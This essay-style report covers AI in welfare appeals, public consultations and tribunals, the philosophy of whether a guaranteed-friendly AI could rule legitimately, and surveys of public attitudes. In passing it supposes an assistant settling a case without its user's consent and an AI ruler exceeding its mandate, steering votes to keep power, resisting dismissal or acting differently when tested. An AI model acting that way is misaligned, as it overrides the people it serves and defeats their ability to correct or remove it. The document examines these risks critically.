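The quickest way to reduce demand is to make appealing harder. In England and Wales, suing for money costs between £35 and £10,000 in court fees, which the National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* describes as an effective filter. But fees deter poor claimants as well as weak claims, and someone who has just lost a benefit is badly placed to pay. Many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications. The Fair Work Commission has chosen a milder measure. Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for it has had to say so and check the content, according to Clayton Utz's *Mopping up AI Slop*. This may reduce invented case law but won't reduce the number of claims much.

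A better form would help Ana's agency more. If it asked whether last month's income was typical and let her attach three payslips, neither she nor her assistant would need to write 20 pages. The agency could also use the appeals to find its mistakes. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI for Administrative Justice* (2024) says agencies still neglect this old idea, so they repeat the same errors and send tribunals the same cases. Software could sort 3,000 appeals by cause in a morning. But even if correcting the one-month rule again removed 60% of new appeals, the backlog would grow by 800 a week.

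### Comments by the thousand

AI also makes it easier to comment on proposed rules. When each response took a lawyer a week, the charity with two lawyers could answer only 17 of 100 proposals in 60 days. If AI cut the work to one day each, the charity could answer about 86. But a company or campaign could use the same tools to send thousands of letters that appear to come from different people.

Schmitz and colleagues found apparent surges in comments on local plans in the UK, on environmental assessments in Germany and on Japan's energy strategy. Japanese authorities blocked some submissions by internet address, and officials in Germany and Japan dismissed responses in batches. These measures appear to have helped the officials cope.

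Officials can cope with a mass of comments without hearing the objections in them. Because a consultation is not a vote, ten thousand copies of one argument should count for no more than a single good statement of it. But an official who rejects the whole batch might miss a letter from the only person who has noticed that the one-month rule hurts people whose wages arrive late. Dismissing comments can also be legally risky, as South Africa's parliament learned when it considered only a fifth of the comments on its procurement law.

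Some British authorities use AI to measure the sentiment of comments. This shows them how many people are angry, which they may already know. It would be more useful for the AI to group comments by argument, and for an official to read a few from each group and every comment that fits no group. The authority should publish the groups so that people can check whether their argument is included.

### Letting AI decide the appeals

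AI could decide appeals as well as write them. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, has suggested that people might come to prefer machines because they would be much quicker and cheaper than waiting for a human judge. At one minute per appeal, a program could decide the 3,000 weekly appeals at Ana's agency in just over two days.

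Actual uses are much more limited. British immigration tribunals face a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. Their judges may use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to summarise evidence, produce timelines and help write decisions. They are not supposed to use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for the judgment.

That division keeps a judge answerable but limits how much time AI can save. If ten officials had to sign off all 3,000 appeals in their combined 350 hours, they would have seven minutes for each. An official who has seven minutes and a fluent draft is in much the same position as the reviewers who approve the original automated decisions. A summary can also affect the outcome of a case without anyone noticing. If it leaves out the letter from Ana's employer, the judge may never learn that the €600 was overdue.

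Using AI on both sides of a complaint doesn't necessarily save work. South Africa's National Financial Ombud receives AI-written complaints of 150 pages or more, and financial institutions use AI to reply. The ombud's staff have to read both, and its own responses still come from people, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*.

A safer way to gain speed would be to let a program grant an appeal but not reject one. If tax records confirmed that Ana normally earns €1,600, the program could grant her appeal the same day. Officials would decide the difficult cases. Wrongful approvals would cost the agency money, and people would learn what evidence the program accepts. In Brazil, some applicants have already tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. The program should therefore rely on records that the applicant doesn't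 supply.

If a government also let AI reject appeals, it would have to name someone who could reopen a rejected appeal and be held accountable for a pattern of bad rejections. Otherwise, one program could decide against Ana and another could reject her appeal, without her ever reaching anyone who could change either program. If both programs used the same underlying model, the second might also repeat the first one's mistake.

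### Speaking for someone and deciding for her

So far Ana has told her assistant what she wants. It drafts an appeal, she reads and sends it, and the objection is hers even though she didn't choose the words. An assistant could also infer what she wants from her messages, her spending and her past decisions, and act without asking.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, examine a similar difference between tools for finding common ground in a large group. Some collect and summarise people's views, while others use what a person has already said to predict how she would rate a statement she has not seen. Revel and Pénigaud think such tools can help people discover what they have in common, but they warn against making the output binding. People's preferences depend partly on the circumstances in which they have to decide, so a program can't simply infer them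 in advance. They recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer briefly interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country.

Suppose the agency offers Ana €1,200 to drop her appeal. Her rent is due and she has accepted quick settlements before, so her AI assistant accepts the offer. It may have predicted her answer correctly, but she hasn't consented to the settlement. If the agency had asked her, she might have refused because a ruling could help the 500 other people with the same problem.

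If an assistant lodges an objection Ana didn't want, she can usually withdraw it, but a settlement she didn't want may end her case. It would therefore be reasonable to let an assistant lodge an objection to meet a deadline, but require it to ask her before it settles or withdraws one. However, if half of the agency's 20,000 weekly decisions were refusals and every assistant objected automatically, the agency would receive 10,000 appeals a week, 25 times as many as it can decide.

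As of 2026, there seem to be no published figures on how often an AI representative makes the choice its user would have made in a dispute with a government. Even an assistant that matched its user's choice 90% of the time would have only a 35% chance of matching ten choices in a row, if its errors were independent. A high overall rate could also hide errors that fall mostly on people with unusual circumstances, who are often the ones that automated decisions misjudge.

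A politician's AI avatar shows how such an error can happen. Mark Sewards, a Labour member of the British parliament, introduced the avatar to answer his constituents. Raconteur's *Mark Sewards' AI misfire puts spotlight on bad chatbots* reports that when a reporter asked about cuts to Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, the avatar replied that Sewards opposed them, although he had voted for them. The reporter could check the answer because parliament publishes its members' votes, but nobody keeps a record of what Ana would have chosen.

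## Whether a guaranteed-friendly AI could rule legitimately

So far, software has governed badly by getting people's wages or wishes wrong, or by serving whoever controls it. Better engineering and institutions might reduce these faults, but some philosophers think AI rule would be objectionable even without them.

Suppose an AI governs a country better than any group of people could. Hospitals have enough beds, and Ana gets her housing benefit the day she becomes entitled to it. Everybody knows the AI is certain never to act against people's interests. Does it have the right to make binding decisions, or are people just lucky to have it?

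Citizens' control over those who govern them is the only one of Bovens's reasons for wanting accountability that would still apply to a guaranteed-friendly AI. Imagining such an AI is a way to test whether that control matters apart from its results.

### Three different guarantees

People who call an AI "guaranteed friendly" could mean at least three things.

- **It will not harm us.** This is a prediction. The AI could cut off Ana's benefit out of spite, but it never does.
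- **It cannot harm us.** Perhaps the payment system rejects any unjust order, so the AI lacks the power. Or it has the power, but its design makes it unable ever to want to use it that way.
- **We can stop it.** People can reverse the AI's decisions or remove it, and it can't prevent them.

An ordinary elected government offers only the last of these, because it can do great harm but voters can dismiss it. Nobody can dismiss an absolute monarch, even a kindly one who never hurts anyone.

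### Kind masters

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin used the term "negative liberty" for the idea that people are free when nobody interferes with them. According to *Digital Domination* (2025), some philosophers came to think this idea overlooks a kind of unfreedom. Their alternative is called republican liberty, and Philip Pettit is its best-known defender.

In Pettit's theory, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in her choices. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on his will and nothing forces him to respect her interests as she judges them. A slave whose master always leaves her alone is still dominated, because the master could change his mind at any time. Taxes and laws interfere with everyone, but they need not dominate anyone if people can effectively contest them.

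*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this theory to a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at almost everything. Sparrow argues that the common proposal to make such an AI friendly would still leave people unfree, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify their actions in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to check rulers who fail to do so, by overthrowing them as a last resort. A friendly AI might consult everyone and explain its decisions well, but if it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, people would be safe only because it didn't want to hurt them.

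Sparrow also expects people to pander to such an AI, much as employees try to please a boss who could make their lives miserable. People who pander this way would fail Pettit's eyeball test, which requires being able to look others in the eye as an equal.

Sparrow admits that a guaranteed-friendly AI pushes republican ideas about liberty "to their limits". He still thinks people would be unfree if the AI could harm them but was certain never to want to. But he accepts that they could stay free if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anybody could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would count as a genuine agent. He also warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

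### From "it could if it wanted to" to "we are unfree"

Many people could do terrible things if they wanted to. A surgeon could kill an unconscious patient, but the patient isn't her slave, and a republican theorist can explain this by pointing to the laws that would punish her. Nothing outside a guaranteed-friendly AI would punish it. Could its inability to want to harm people explain why the people it rules aren't its slaves?

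The answer depends partly on what freedom is. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, distinguishes freedom from interference, freedom from the *risk* of interference, and freedom from the *possibility* of arbitrary interference. The risk can be written as:

expected harm = chance of interference × harm if it happens

If an AI has no chance of turning unfriendly, the expected harm from that is zero, however powerful the AI is. Someone who cares only about risk will see no loss of freedom. A republican theorist will answer that a slave doesn't become free as her master becomes more reliably kind, because he could still mistreat her if he wanted to. That is convincing as long as he might change. If he can't change, he will never want to mistreat her, and it is less clear that she is at his mercy.

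Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that no such God exists. Luck expects many people to reject that conclusion. He also answers Sparrow's doubt about agency by arguing that a decent person may be unable to want to torture a child for fun and is still an agent.

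A republican could accept the conclusion about God, as some atheists do. Luck's version of God might also never intervene in the world, whereas the AI would set tax rates every year. But his comparison shows that an inability to want something isn't obviously a defect in an agent.

A different example helps show what remains of Sparrow's worry. Suppose an operation leaves a slave's owner unable to want anything the slave objects to. She is in no danger from him, but the law still treats her as his property. If she objects to this and asks him to free her, he will. If he could refuse because he was sure she was better off with him, the operation would have made him serve her interests as he sees them, rather than as she sees them.

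An AI that can't act against people's interests *as they judge them* has to step down when they ask, so a guarantee that it can't harm them includes a guarantee that they can stop it. If it would stay in power for their own good, it is acting on its own view of their interests, which Pettit counts as domination, however kind the motive. Sparrow's step from "it could if it wanted to" to "we are unfree" is therefore weak against an AI that will always defer to people, but much stronger against one that would overrule them for their own good.

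Luck's main objection is that people shouldn't want complete freedom from domination. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. An AI that can never act against human interests lets the attack happen, while one that can act against them stops it. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them for the right reasons, though he isn't confident that an AI would be the right kind of agent to do this.

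His example shows that the guarantee protects only the people the AI serves, while foreigners and future generations might need protection from those people. However, a power to prevent atrocities is much narrower than a right to rule, just as a passer-by's right to stop an assault does not include a right to tax the attacker.

### The right decision by the wrong decider

Lazar's case against what he calls automatic authorities, automated systems used to exercise power over people, doesn't depend on Pettit's theory alone. He argues that any power of some people over others raises objections based on individual freedom, social equality and a community's right to shape its own affairs. Good results may outweigh these objections, but they can't fully answer them. The objections can be fully answered only if power serves the right ends, follows the right procedures and belongs to the right people.

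Lazar illustrates the last condition with COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. Apple and Google chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing by health officials. He leaves open whether the companies struck the right balance, but argues that public health authorities in democracies should have made that choice.

The guarantee of friendliness covers only the AI's ends. The AI could also follow good procedures by giving reasons, treating like cases alike and hearing complaints. But Lazar thinks the more an institution affects people's lives, the more important it is that its authority comes from those people, and few institutions would affect them more than this AI.

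The AI may not even be the one that rules. By Lazar's rough test, something has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could act otherwise and isn't under anyone else's effective control. An AI that can't want to act otherwise may fail this test. In that case, the people who fixed its aims arguably hold the power, even if they died long ago.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on public equality, the idea that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. Equal voting does this because Ana can see that her vote counts as much as her landlord's, even when she loses. An AI might give her interests the same weight as his, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that people may be unable to tell whether a far more capable ruler is treating them as equals.

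A defender of AI rule could reply that no citizen would have power over any other, which is more than most democracies achieve. A landlord, for example, couldn't get a law changed by donating to a party. This is a good reply to the worry that some people would rank above others, but citizens would still have no say in how they are ruled. The reply also fails if the AI's designers kept any influence over it.

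### Reasons to obey it anyway

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when people do better at what they already have reason to do by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. Ana has reason to pay her fair share towards other people's housing, but she can't work out how much that is. If the AI can, she does better by paying the amount it sets.

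Raz adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. An AI might therefore have authority over building safety but not over whom Ana marries, even if it would choose her a better husband. Authority can also vary from person to person, so a government may have none over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety.

This is probably the best route to legitimacy for a guaranteed-friendly AI. It doesn't require Ana to understand the AI's reasoning or to have voted for it. Rost agrees that it is the most promising route but objects that people need to be able to check whether an authority helps them. A far more capable AI could change society so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the statistics that people use to judge it. That is a serious problem for any real AI, but the objection has much less force in the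 thought experiment, where people already know that the AI is reliable.

*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. One reason to agree is that if two governments issued the same wise laws, one after an election and the other after a coup, many people would say that only the first had the right to do so.

Someone who judges governments purely by their results will deny this and question the value of voting. Suppose the AI would prevent 10,000 early deaths a year that an elected government would not. Anyone who rejects its rule has to explain to those people's families why having a say matters more. Even critics of AI rule make some concessions: Lazar allows that good ends might override his objections, and Sparrow accepts that people might in some circumstances have to agree to become an AI's pets.

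But having a good reason to accept a ruler doesn't always give that ruler a right to rule. A ship's passengers may be wise to obey a hijacker if only he can steer the ship through a storm, but they would not owe him obedience once they were safe.

### Choosing a ruler by vote

People could try to give the AI the right to rule by voting for it. Under the consent theory, one of five accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, an authority is legitimate only if its subjects have consented to it.

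Suppose 60% vote to put the AI in charge permanently. The other 40% haven't consented. Losers usually have a reason to accept an election result because they can try again, but here they can't. The electorate also changes. If people vote from age 18 until they die at 80, all age groups are equally large and support is the same in each, then the share of the electorate that voted for the AI after *t* years is:

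60% × (62 − *t*) ÷ 62

It falls below half after a little more than ten years and is down to 30% after 31.

Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but later citizens can usually amend them. Germany's constitution forbids some amendments, including any that would abolish democracy, but this ban protects later citizens' power to govern themselves. A permanent transfer of authority to an AI would remove that power. A vote can therefore give the AI authority over later citizens only if they can take that authority back.

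If they couldn't, they might still obey the AI because they believed it had a right to rule, but that would give it only what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls de facto authority.

### An AI with a limited mandate

Rost describes a government that includes an AI far more capable than any human institution. The constitution limits the AI to a particular task, such as monitoring threats to human survival or checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions keep full authority over everything else, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must periodically renew it. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, which is a weaker assumption than guaranteed friendliness.

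He then applies six tests and finds structural failures in four, meaning failures caused by the gap in ability rather than by a particular design.

Better institutions might solve two of these problems. The AI's mandate would tend to grow, but independent courts could resist that. Society would also depend on a single system, but having several AIs check each other might avoid this.

Rost thinks the other two need new political theory. Citizens can't judge a justification they can't follow, and they can't effectively contest a ruler that outperforms them at everything. He distinguishes opaque reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from incomprehensible reasoning, which no human could follow even with full access. If the AI's reasoning were only opaque, the problem of justification would become a technical one.

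The remaining tests are whether people can hold the AI accountable and whether they can correct it or shut it down. Rost thinks passing these tests depends more on technical progress, although he doubts that this is entirely true of accountability.

His most useful observation is that these safeguards could fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and choose a different one next time. Understanding a vastly superior AI, holding it to account and contesting its decisions would all require the ability to judge its work, so people who lacked that ability would lose all three safeguards.

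Rost judges a superhuman ruler by standards that philosophers devised for human ones, which might seem to assume his conclusion. He replies that the same tests distinguish between existing human institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and the EU less well on non-domination. This reply won't persuade anyone who thinks only results matter, and Rost accepts that a more permissive theory might be possible if someone could find another basis for legitimacy.

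### Whether people could still dismiss it

A right to dismiss the AI is of little use if nobody can manage without it. Suppose 10% of a ministry's experienced officials leave each year and the AI takes over their work. After ten years about 35% of them remain, and after 20 years about 12%. Voters may still have the legal right to switch the AI off, but pensions would go unpaid if they did.

Good performance makes this worse. Rost expects legislatures to hand over more tasks because the AI did well with earlier ones. In a crisis, the AI might exceed its mandate and receive approval afterwards because it succeeded. It could also correctly point out that housing policy affects health and health affects the budget. Each extension might be sensible and have majority support.

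A government could preserve the right to leave by keeping enough trained staff and running each service without the AI for a few weeks a year, as hospitals test their emergency generators. Services would be worse in those weeks, and some people would suffer. A friendly AI might advise against accepting that harm to keep the ability to leave.

The AI could also influence the vote. Lazar notes that a tiny effect on each person can add up to a great deal of power in an evenly divided country. If 49% want to renew the AI's mandate and the information it provides changes the minds of two voters in every 100, it wins with 51%. It could do this without lying. Ministers try to persuade voters too, but they face an opposition and a press they don't control. People would need sources of information the AI didn't control, including some that were often less accurate.

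The guarantee also contains a conflict. Suppose voters dismiss the AI and it correctly predicts that they will be worse off without it. If stepping down counts as acting against their interests, it has to stay. If it steps down anyway, it puts their decision above their welfare. Its designers must therefore choose which of the two takes priority.

Roman dictators could hold emergency power for at most six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days, as soon as he had dealt with the crisis. Rost points out that such a ruler lived among people who expected him to resign and could punish him for staying. A superintelligent AI might step down just as promptly, but people would be relying on its design rather than on their own power to make it leave.

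### Blocking a popular law

Suppose 70% of citizens support a law that would let people spend their pension savings now. The AI knows that a third of those who did so would be poor in old age. It explains this clearly, and support stays at 70%. Parliament passes the law and the AI blocks it.

| Basis of legitimacy | Was the AI entitled to block the law? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
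| Results alone | Yes, if preventing poverty is the better result overall | People value making the choice themselves enough to outweigh the poverty |
| Service conception | Only if a sound pension matters more than deciding for oneself | The law also affects other people, such as taxpayers who would have to support the poor |
| Non-domination | No, however good the result | The AI can only delay the law, and parliament can pass it again |
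| Right ends, procedures and people | The end may be right, but the AI may lack the authority | Citizens have given it this task and can have its decision reviewed |
| Public equality | No, because its judgement replaces citizens' equal say | The law itself denies some citizens equal standing |
| Authorisation by vote | Yes, if voters gave it this power | Voters can no longer withdraw the power |
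| Limited mandate | No, unless the mandate covers pensions | An override lets people reverse the block |

A power to delay the law would satisfy more of these accounts than a veto would. If the AI could delay the law for three months and publish its forecast, people would have time to reconsider, much as suspensive effect gives a court time to hear an objection. Parliament could then pass the law again. If it did, some people would end up poor whom a veto would have protected, so someone who judges legitimacy strictly by results would still prefer the veto.

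The case for a veto is stronger if the majority would harm other people. If the 70% had voted to take away a minority's pensions, a constitutional court might strike down the law, and few people would call that tyranny. But citizens can argue before a court, replace its judges over time and usually amend the constitution it applies. An AI with the same power would need similar limits.

### Whose interests, and as judged by whom?

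An AI guaranteed never to act against people's interests would still have to weigh one person's interests against another's when they conflict. A tax that pays for Ana's benefit, for example, costs her neighbour money. If the AI could do nothing that left anyone worse off, it could hardly govern at all.

It can't always leave the weighing to the majority. Suppose a town can use an empty site for flats, a park or a clinic, and its residents fall into three equal groups:

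| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flats | Park | Clinic |
| B | Park | Clinic | Flats |
| C | Clinic | Flats | Park |

Suppose an AI must choose whether to build flats, a park or a clinic in a town. Two thirds of residents prefer flats to a park, two thirds prefer a park to a clinic, and two thirds prefer a clinic to flats. Whatever the AI builds, and however intelligent it is, two thirds of the town would have preferred something else. This is why Revel and Pénigaud treat the will of the people as indeterminate. There are reasonable ways to represent it, but no single correct answer exists before people choose a procedure.

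Somebody therefore has to decide how the AI weighs interests. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare leaving this decision to ethics experts with leaving it to the people affected. A proof that certain values were correct might justify imposing them, but reasonable people disagree even about whether such a proof is possible. This leaves a gap in the justification, which supporters of a democratic approach hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that either approach is enough by itself and suggest combining them, with safeguards against a monopoly over AI.

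People also change their minds. England and Wales criminalised sex between men until 1967. An AI designed in 1950 to protect people's interests as most people then understood them would probably have kept the law, and might have treated a campaign for repeal as a threat to public welfare. An AI designed to follow public opinion as it changed would have had to allow that campaign, including arguments that most people then found shocking.

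An AI that tracks people's current views isn't bound to the views they held in 1950, but it may have helped to form the current ones. It also has to decide which of a person's wishes to follow when they change over time. At 30, Ana may want to spend her pension savings, and at 70 she may wish that somebody had stopped her. Neither wish is obviously the one the AI should follow. A right to contest the AI's decisions won't settle this either, but it lets Ana object while a decision still affects her.

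### What developers can promise now

These arguments of principle don't depend on current technology, which offers nothing close to the guarantee. The safety reports developers publish with new AI models describe tests, safeguards and remaining risks. There seems to be no 2026 report that guarantees a model will never act against people's interests.

Testing alone could not guarantee that an AI is friendly. If a model passed all of 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or about six failures a week at 20,000 decisions a week. This estimate also assumes that real cases resemble the tests and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

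Rost also finds that no one has shown how to ensure that a system far more capable than people would accept correction or shutdown. Researchers can identify individual features inside current models, but they can't yet use them to explain how a model reaches its decisions.

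## What citizens accept when machines decide

The share of people who seem to want AI to govern ranges from under 4% to 75%, depending on the question and the country. Much of that range comes from questions that mix up four preferences: disliking current politicians, wanting advice from AI, accepting AI in routine cases, and giving AI the final say.

### Giving parliament's seats to an algorithm

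*European Tech Insights 2021*, a widely reported survey by Spain's IE University, asked people how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". In Europe, 51% were in favour, with support ranging from 66% in Spain to 31% in the UK. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60% of Americans opposed it. NBC Washington puts the whole sample at 2,769 people in 11 countries. If each country had an equal share, about 250 people, chance alone could move a national figure by six points.

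The question combines fewer politicians, an algorithm and maximised interests, so a person who wants only fewer politicians might well say yes. The published results also include no "don't know" answers. In the same survey, 41% of Europeans chose "I don't know" when asked whether Europe should side with the United States or China, so many people would probably have wanted that option here too.

Oscar Jonsson, the academic director of the university's research centre, connected the result to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy", according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). Europeans in the same survey named ending corruption as the most important step towards restoring their belief in democracy, which fits his explanation.

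Two years earlier, IE University had asked a simpler question. *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that a quarter of Europeans would let AI make important decisions about running their country. The 2021 question added the removal of politicians and a promise to serve the respondent's interests, so the two results don't show that support doubled.

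The 2021 survey also asked whether people would rather have a human or AI decide on their own welfare payments. Only 30% of Europeans chose AI, although the question began with the statement that AI is often more accurate than humans. In Spain, 41% chose AI, while 66% supported giving seats in parliament to an algorithm. Many people may well have answered the question about parliament based on what they thought of its members, since it would be strange to trust an algorithm with the nation's laws but not with one's own benefits.

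### Thinking AI would do better, but not wanting it to decide

The more recent *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on international surveys by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

The 58% figure needs care because the organisation's *Democracy and AI* review of the year also reports it for a different claim, that AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than local elected representatives. Yet Agnew, the organisation's research director, gives 37% for almost the same claim about government representatives. The lower figure is safer because it recurs across survey rounds. It was nearly 38% in the fourth round, with 1,052 participants, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, and 36.6% in the ninth.

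People can trust a chatbot more than a politician and still trust neither very much. They can also ignore a chatbot, unlike a government. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people trust chatbots but not the companies that make them. A state that handed decisions to AI would probably have to rely on such a company.

In the ninth round, which separates the four preferences most clearly, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. Almost half chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, about a tenth of the share who thought AI could decide better than their representatives.

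| Preference | What people agreed to or chose | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of current politicians | AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives (ninth round) | 36.6% |
| Advice | AI that explains the issues while they decide (ninth round) | 49.7% |
| Routine cases | AI rather than a human deciding on their welfare payments (Europe, 2021) | 30% |
| Final authority | AI deciding community matters on their behalf (ninth round) | 3.7% |

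These rows can't be compared directly, because it is easier to agree with a statement than to pick one option from several, and the European figure comes from another survey. But the gap between support for machines advising and support for machines having final authority comes from a single question, so a difference in wording between surveys can't explain it.

Few people would give AI final authority, and just 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf, so many seem to dislike handing over decisions to anyone. For help with everyday administrative decisions, more chose AI (45.4%) than a human (27.2%). Support falls as the AI comes closer to standing in for them. While 30.6% would let it generate their arguments and 26.6% would let it present them, only 9.5% would send it to a meeting in their place.

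A third would also rather get a quick answer from an AI that applies existing rules than have a longer meeting in person. Much benefits administration involves applying existing rules, and a similar share of Europeans, 30%, would let AI decide on their welfare payments.

All the participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. They all had reliable internet access, and 67% were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that the result isn't a nationally representative poll. The participants are probably more comfortable with AI than the public as a whole, so support for giving AI the final say may be even lower in the general population.

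### Politicians, an AI, or both

Surveys show what people say about AI in general, while an experiment can change one detail of a decision and keep everything else the same. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes an experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, who recruited 572 people through a German online panel in April 2019. All participants read about how the EU divides its annual budget and saw the same chart of the spending. One group read that EU politicians decide, another that an AI system decides alone, and a third that politicians decide after the system makes suggestions.

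People rated the process on five-point scales. The AI acting alone scored about half a point lower than politicians alone on whether citizens could take part, and about a third of a point lower on whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Willingness to accept the decision was also about a third of a point lower. When politicians chose from the AI's suggestions, the process scored as well as politicians alone on fairness and acceptance, but a quarter of a point lower on participation.

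People rated the AI below the politicians, even though they thought the politicians' process gave them almost no say, scoring it 1.9 out of 5 on participation.

Starke and Lünich expected participants to rate the AI higher on results, since the text participants read mentioned using all available data "to deliver optimal results". But when asked whether the process would achieve goals such as protecting the environment, participants gave the politicians 3.37 and the AI 3.15, so they evidently doubted that claim. The panel was not representative, and 59% had been to university, so the size of these gaps may be different for Germany as a whole.

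### What makes people less wary

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies that tested whether people drop their objections once they see that a machine decides well. In the first, 242 people in the United States and Canada read about a new car in which either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions, and rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

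In two later studies, on military and medical decisions, Bigman and Gray told participants that the decision had turned out well, but people still thought it less appropriate for a machine to have made it. This aversion came partly from their tendency to see machines as unable to think fully or to feel. Describing a machine as more capable of feeling did not reduce the aversion, and describing it as more expert did so only when the description made its advantage over the human especially obvious. People were also less averse when the machine only advised a human who made the decision.

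Courts are a useful comparison because they give people things besides a good outcome, such as a chance to speak. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments with Americans. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 people read about a man who wanted a refund for a camera, bail, or a light sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. A human or an algorithm decided the case, with or without a hearing, and the reasoning was either easy to follow or too complex to describe simply. In the algorithm's hearing, the man spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

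On a seven-point scale of fairness, the algorithm scored 0.47 lower than the human. The gap was not clearly wider for sentencing than for the camera, even though a prison term involves moral judgement and a smudged lens doesn't. The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail case and 5,086 people, and found a gap of 0.58. That is about a third of a standard deviation, far smaller than in the driving study. These are the average ratings from the second experiment:

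| | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 |

Offering a hearing or clear reasoning closes a little under half of the gap in ratings between an algorithm and a human judge who doesn't offer the same thing. An algorithm with both should therefore be rated almost as highly as a judge with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", and it could matter because many agencies now refuse claims without a hearing and with poor reasons. But the same improvements raise human judges' ratings at least as much, so a government that could afford to give everyone a hearing before a person would still be rated higher than one that used algorithms.

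Human involvement is the remedy with the most consistent support. It helped in the budget experiment and in Bigman and Gray's work, and other researchers cite *Fair governance with humans and machines* as evidence that more human oversight can make automated public decisions seem fairer. But people in these studies react to an official's presence, not to whether she catches errors. An agency could therefore gain most of the reassurance from an official who approves a file every minute and misses nearly every error.

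In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) ran an experiment with 181 people. An AI interviewer asked them about their personal experience of a policy, and an interactive display then showed those experiences next to the predicted support for each option. Every participant faced a decision that went against their stated preference, but those who used the display saw the process as more legitimate and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views. Political scientists call this losers' consent, the willingness of people who lose to accept the result as fair. The experiment was small. Its AI also helped people hear one another rather than governing them, so the result supports a use of AI that most people in the Global Dialogues already like.

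### How close this comes to a guarantee

None of these participants lived under a guaranteed-friendly AI. Some of the questions come nearer to that than others.

The ninth Global Dialogue provides the closest evidence on whether people would accept being ruled by AI. It asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Many people, including at least 45% of every demographic group, agreed with a reason unrelated to mistakes: humans should decide because they are the ones affected, while the AI "is not affected at all".

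Bigman and Gray's studies with good outcomes had the advantage that the result had already happened, so participants didn't have to trust a forecast. But one good result doesn't guarantee another. It can come from luck, which few people would accept as a reason to trust someone with public money.

To keep accuracy from favoring the human, Chen and colleagues described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate, but this apparently didn't work. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the fairness gap than whether the person being judged had a voice or the judge understood them. The researchers tentatively conclude that hard evidence of an algorithm's accuracy might eventually erase the gap.

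That finding is in tension with the Global Dialogue, where most people refused to let machines make the rules even after granting that they were accurate. The two findings can be partly reconciled. A bail decision applies a rule to one person, and people may care mainly about whether it is right. Making rules for everyone is a different matter. The Dialogue's question also used the word "never", which invites people to answer on principle.

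The deeper difficulty is that a researcher can write "this AI will never harm you" in a questionnaire but can't make participants believe it, and a sensible person wouldn't. Participants who reject the AI may therefore be objecting to machine rule or just doubting the guarantee. Analyzing only participants who say they believe the guarantee doesn't solve this, because people who believe such things are unusual.

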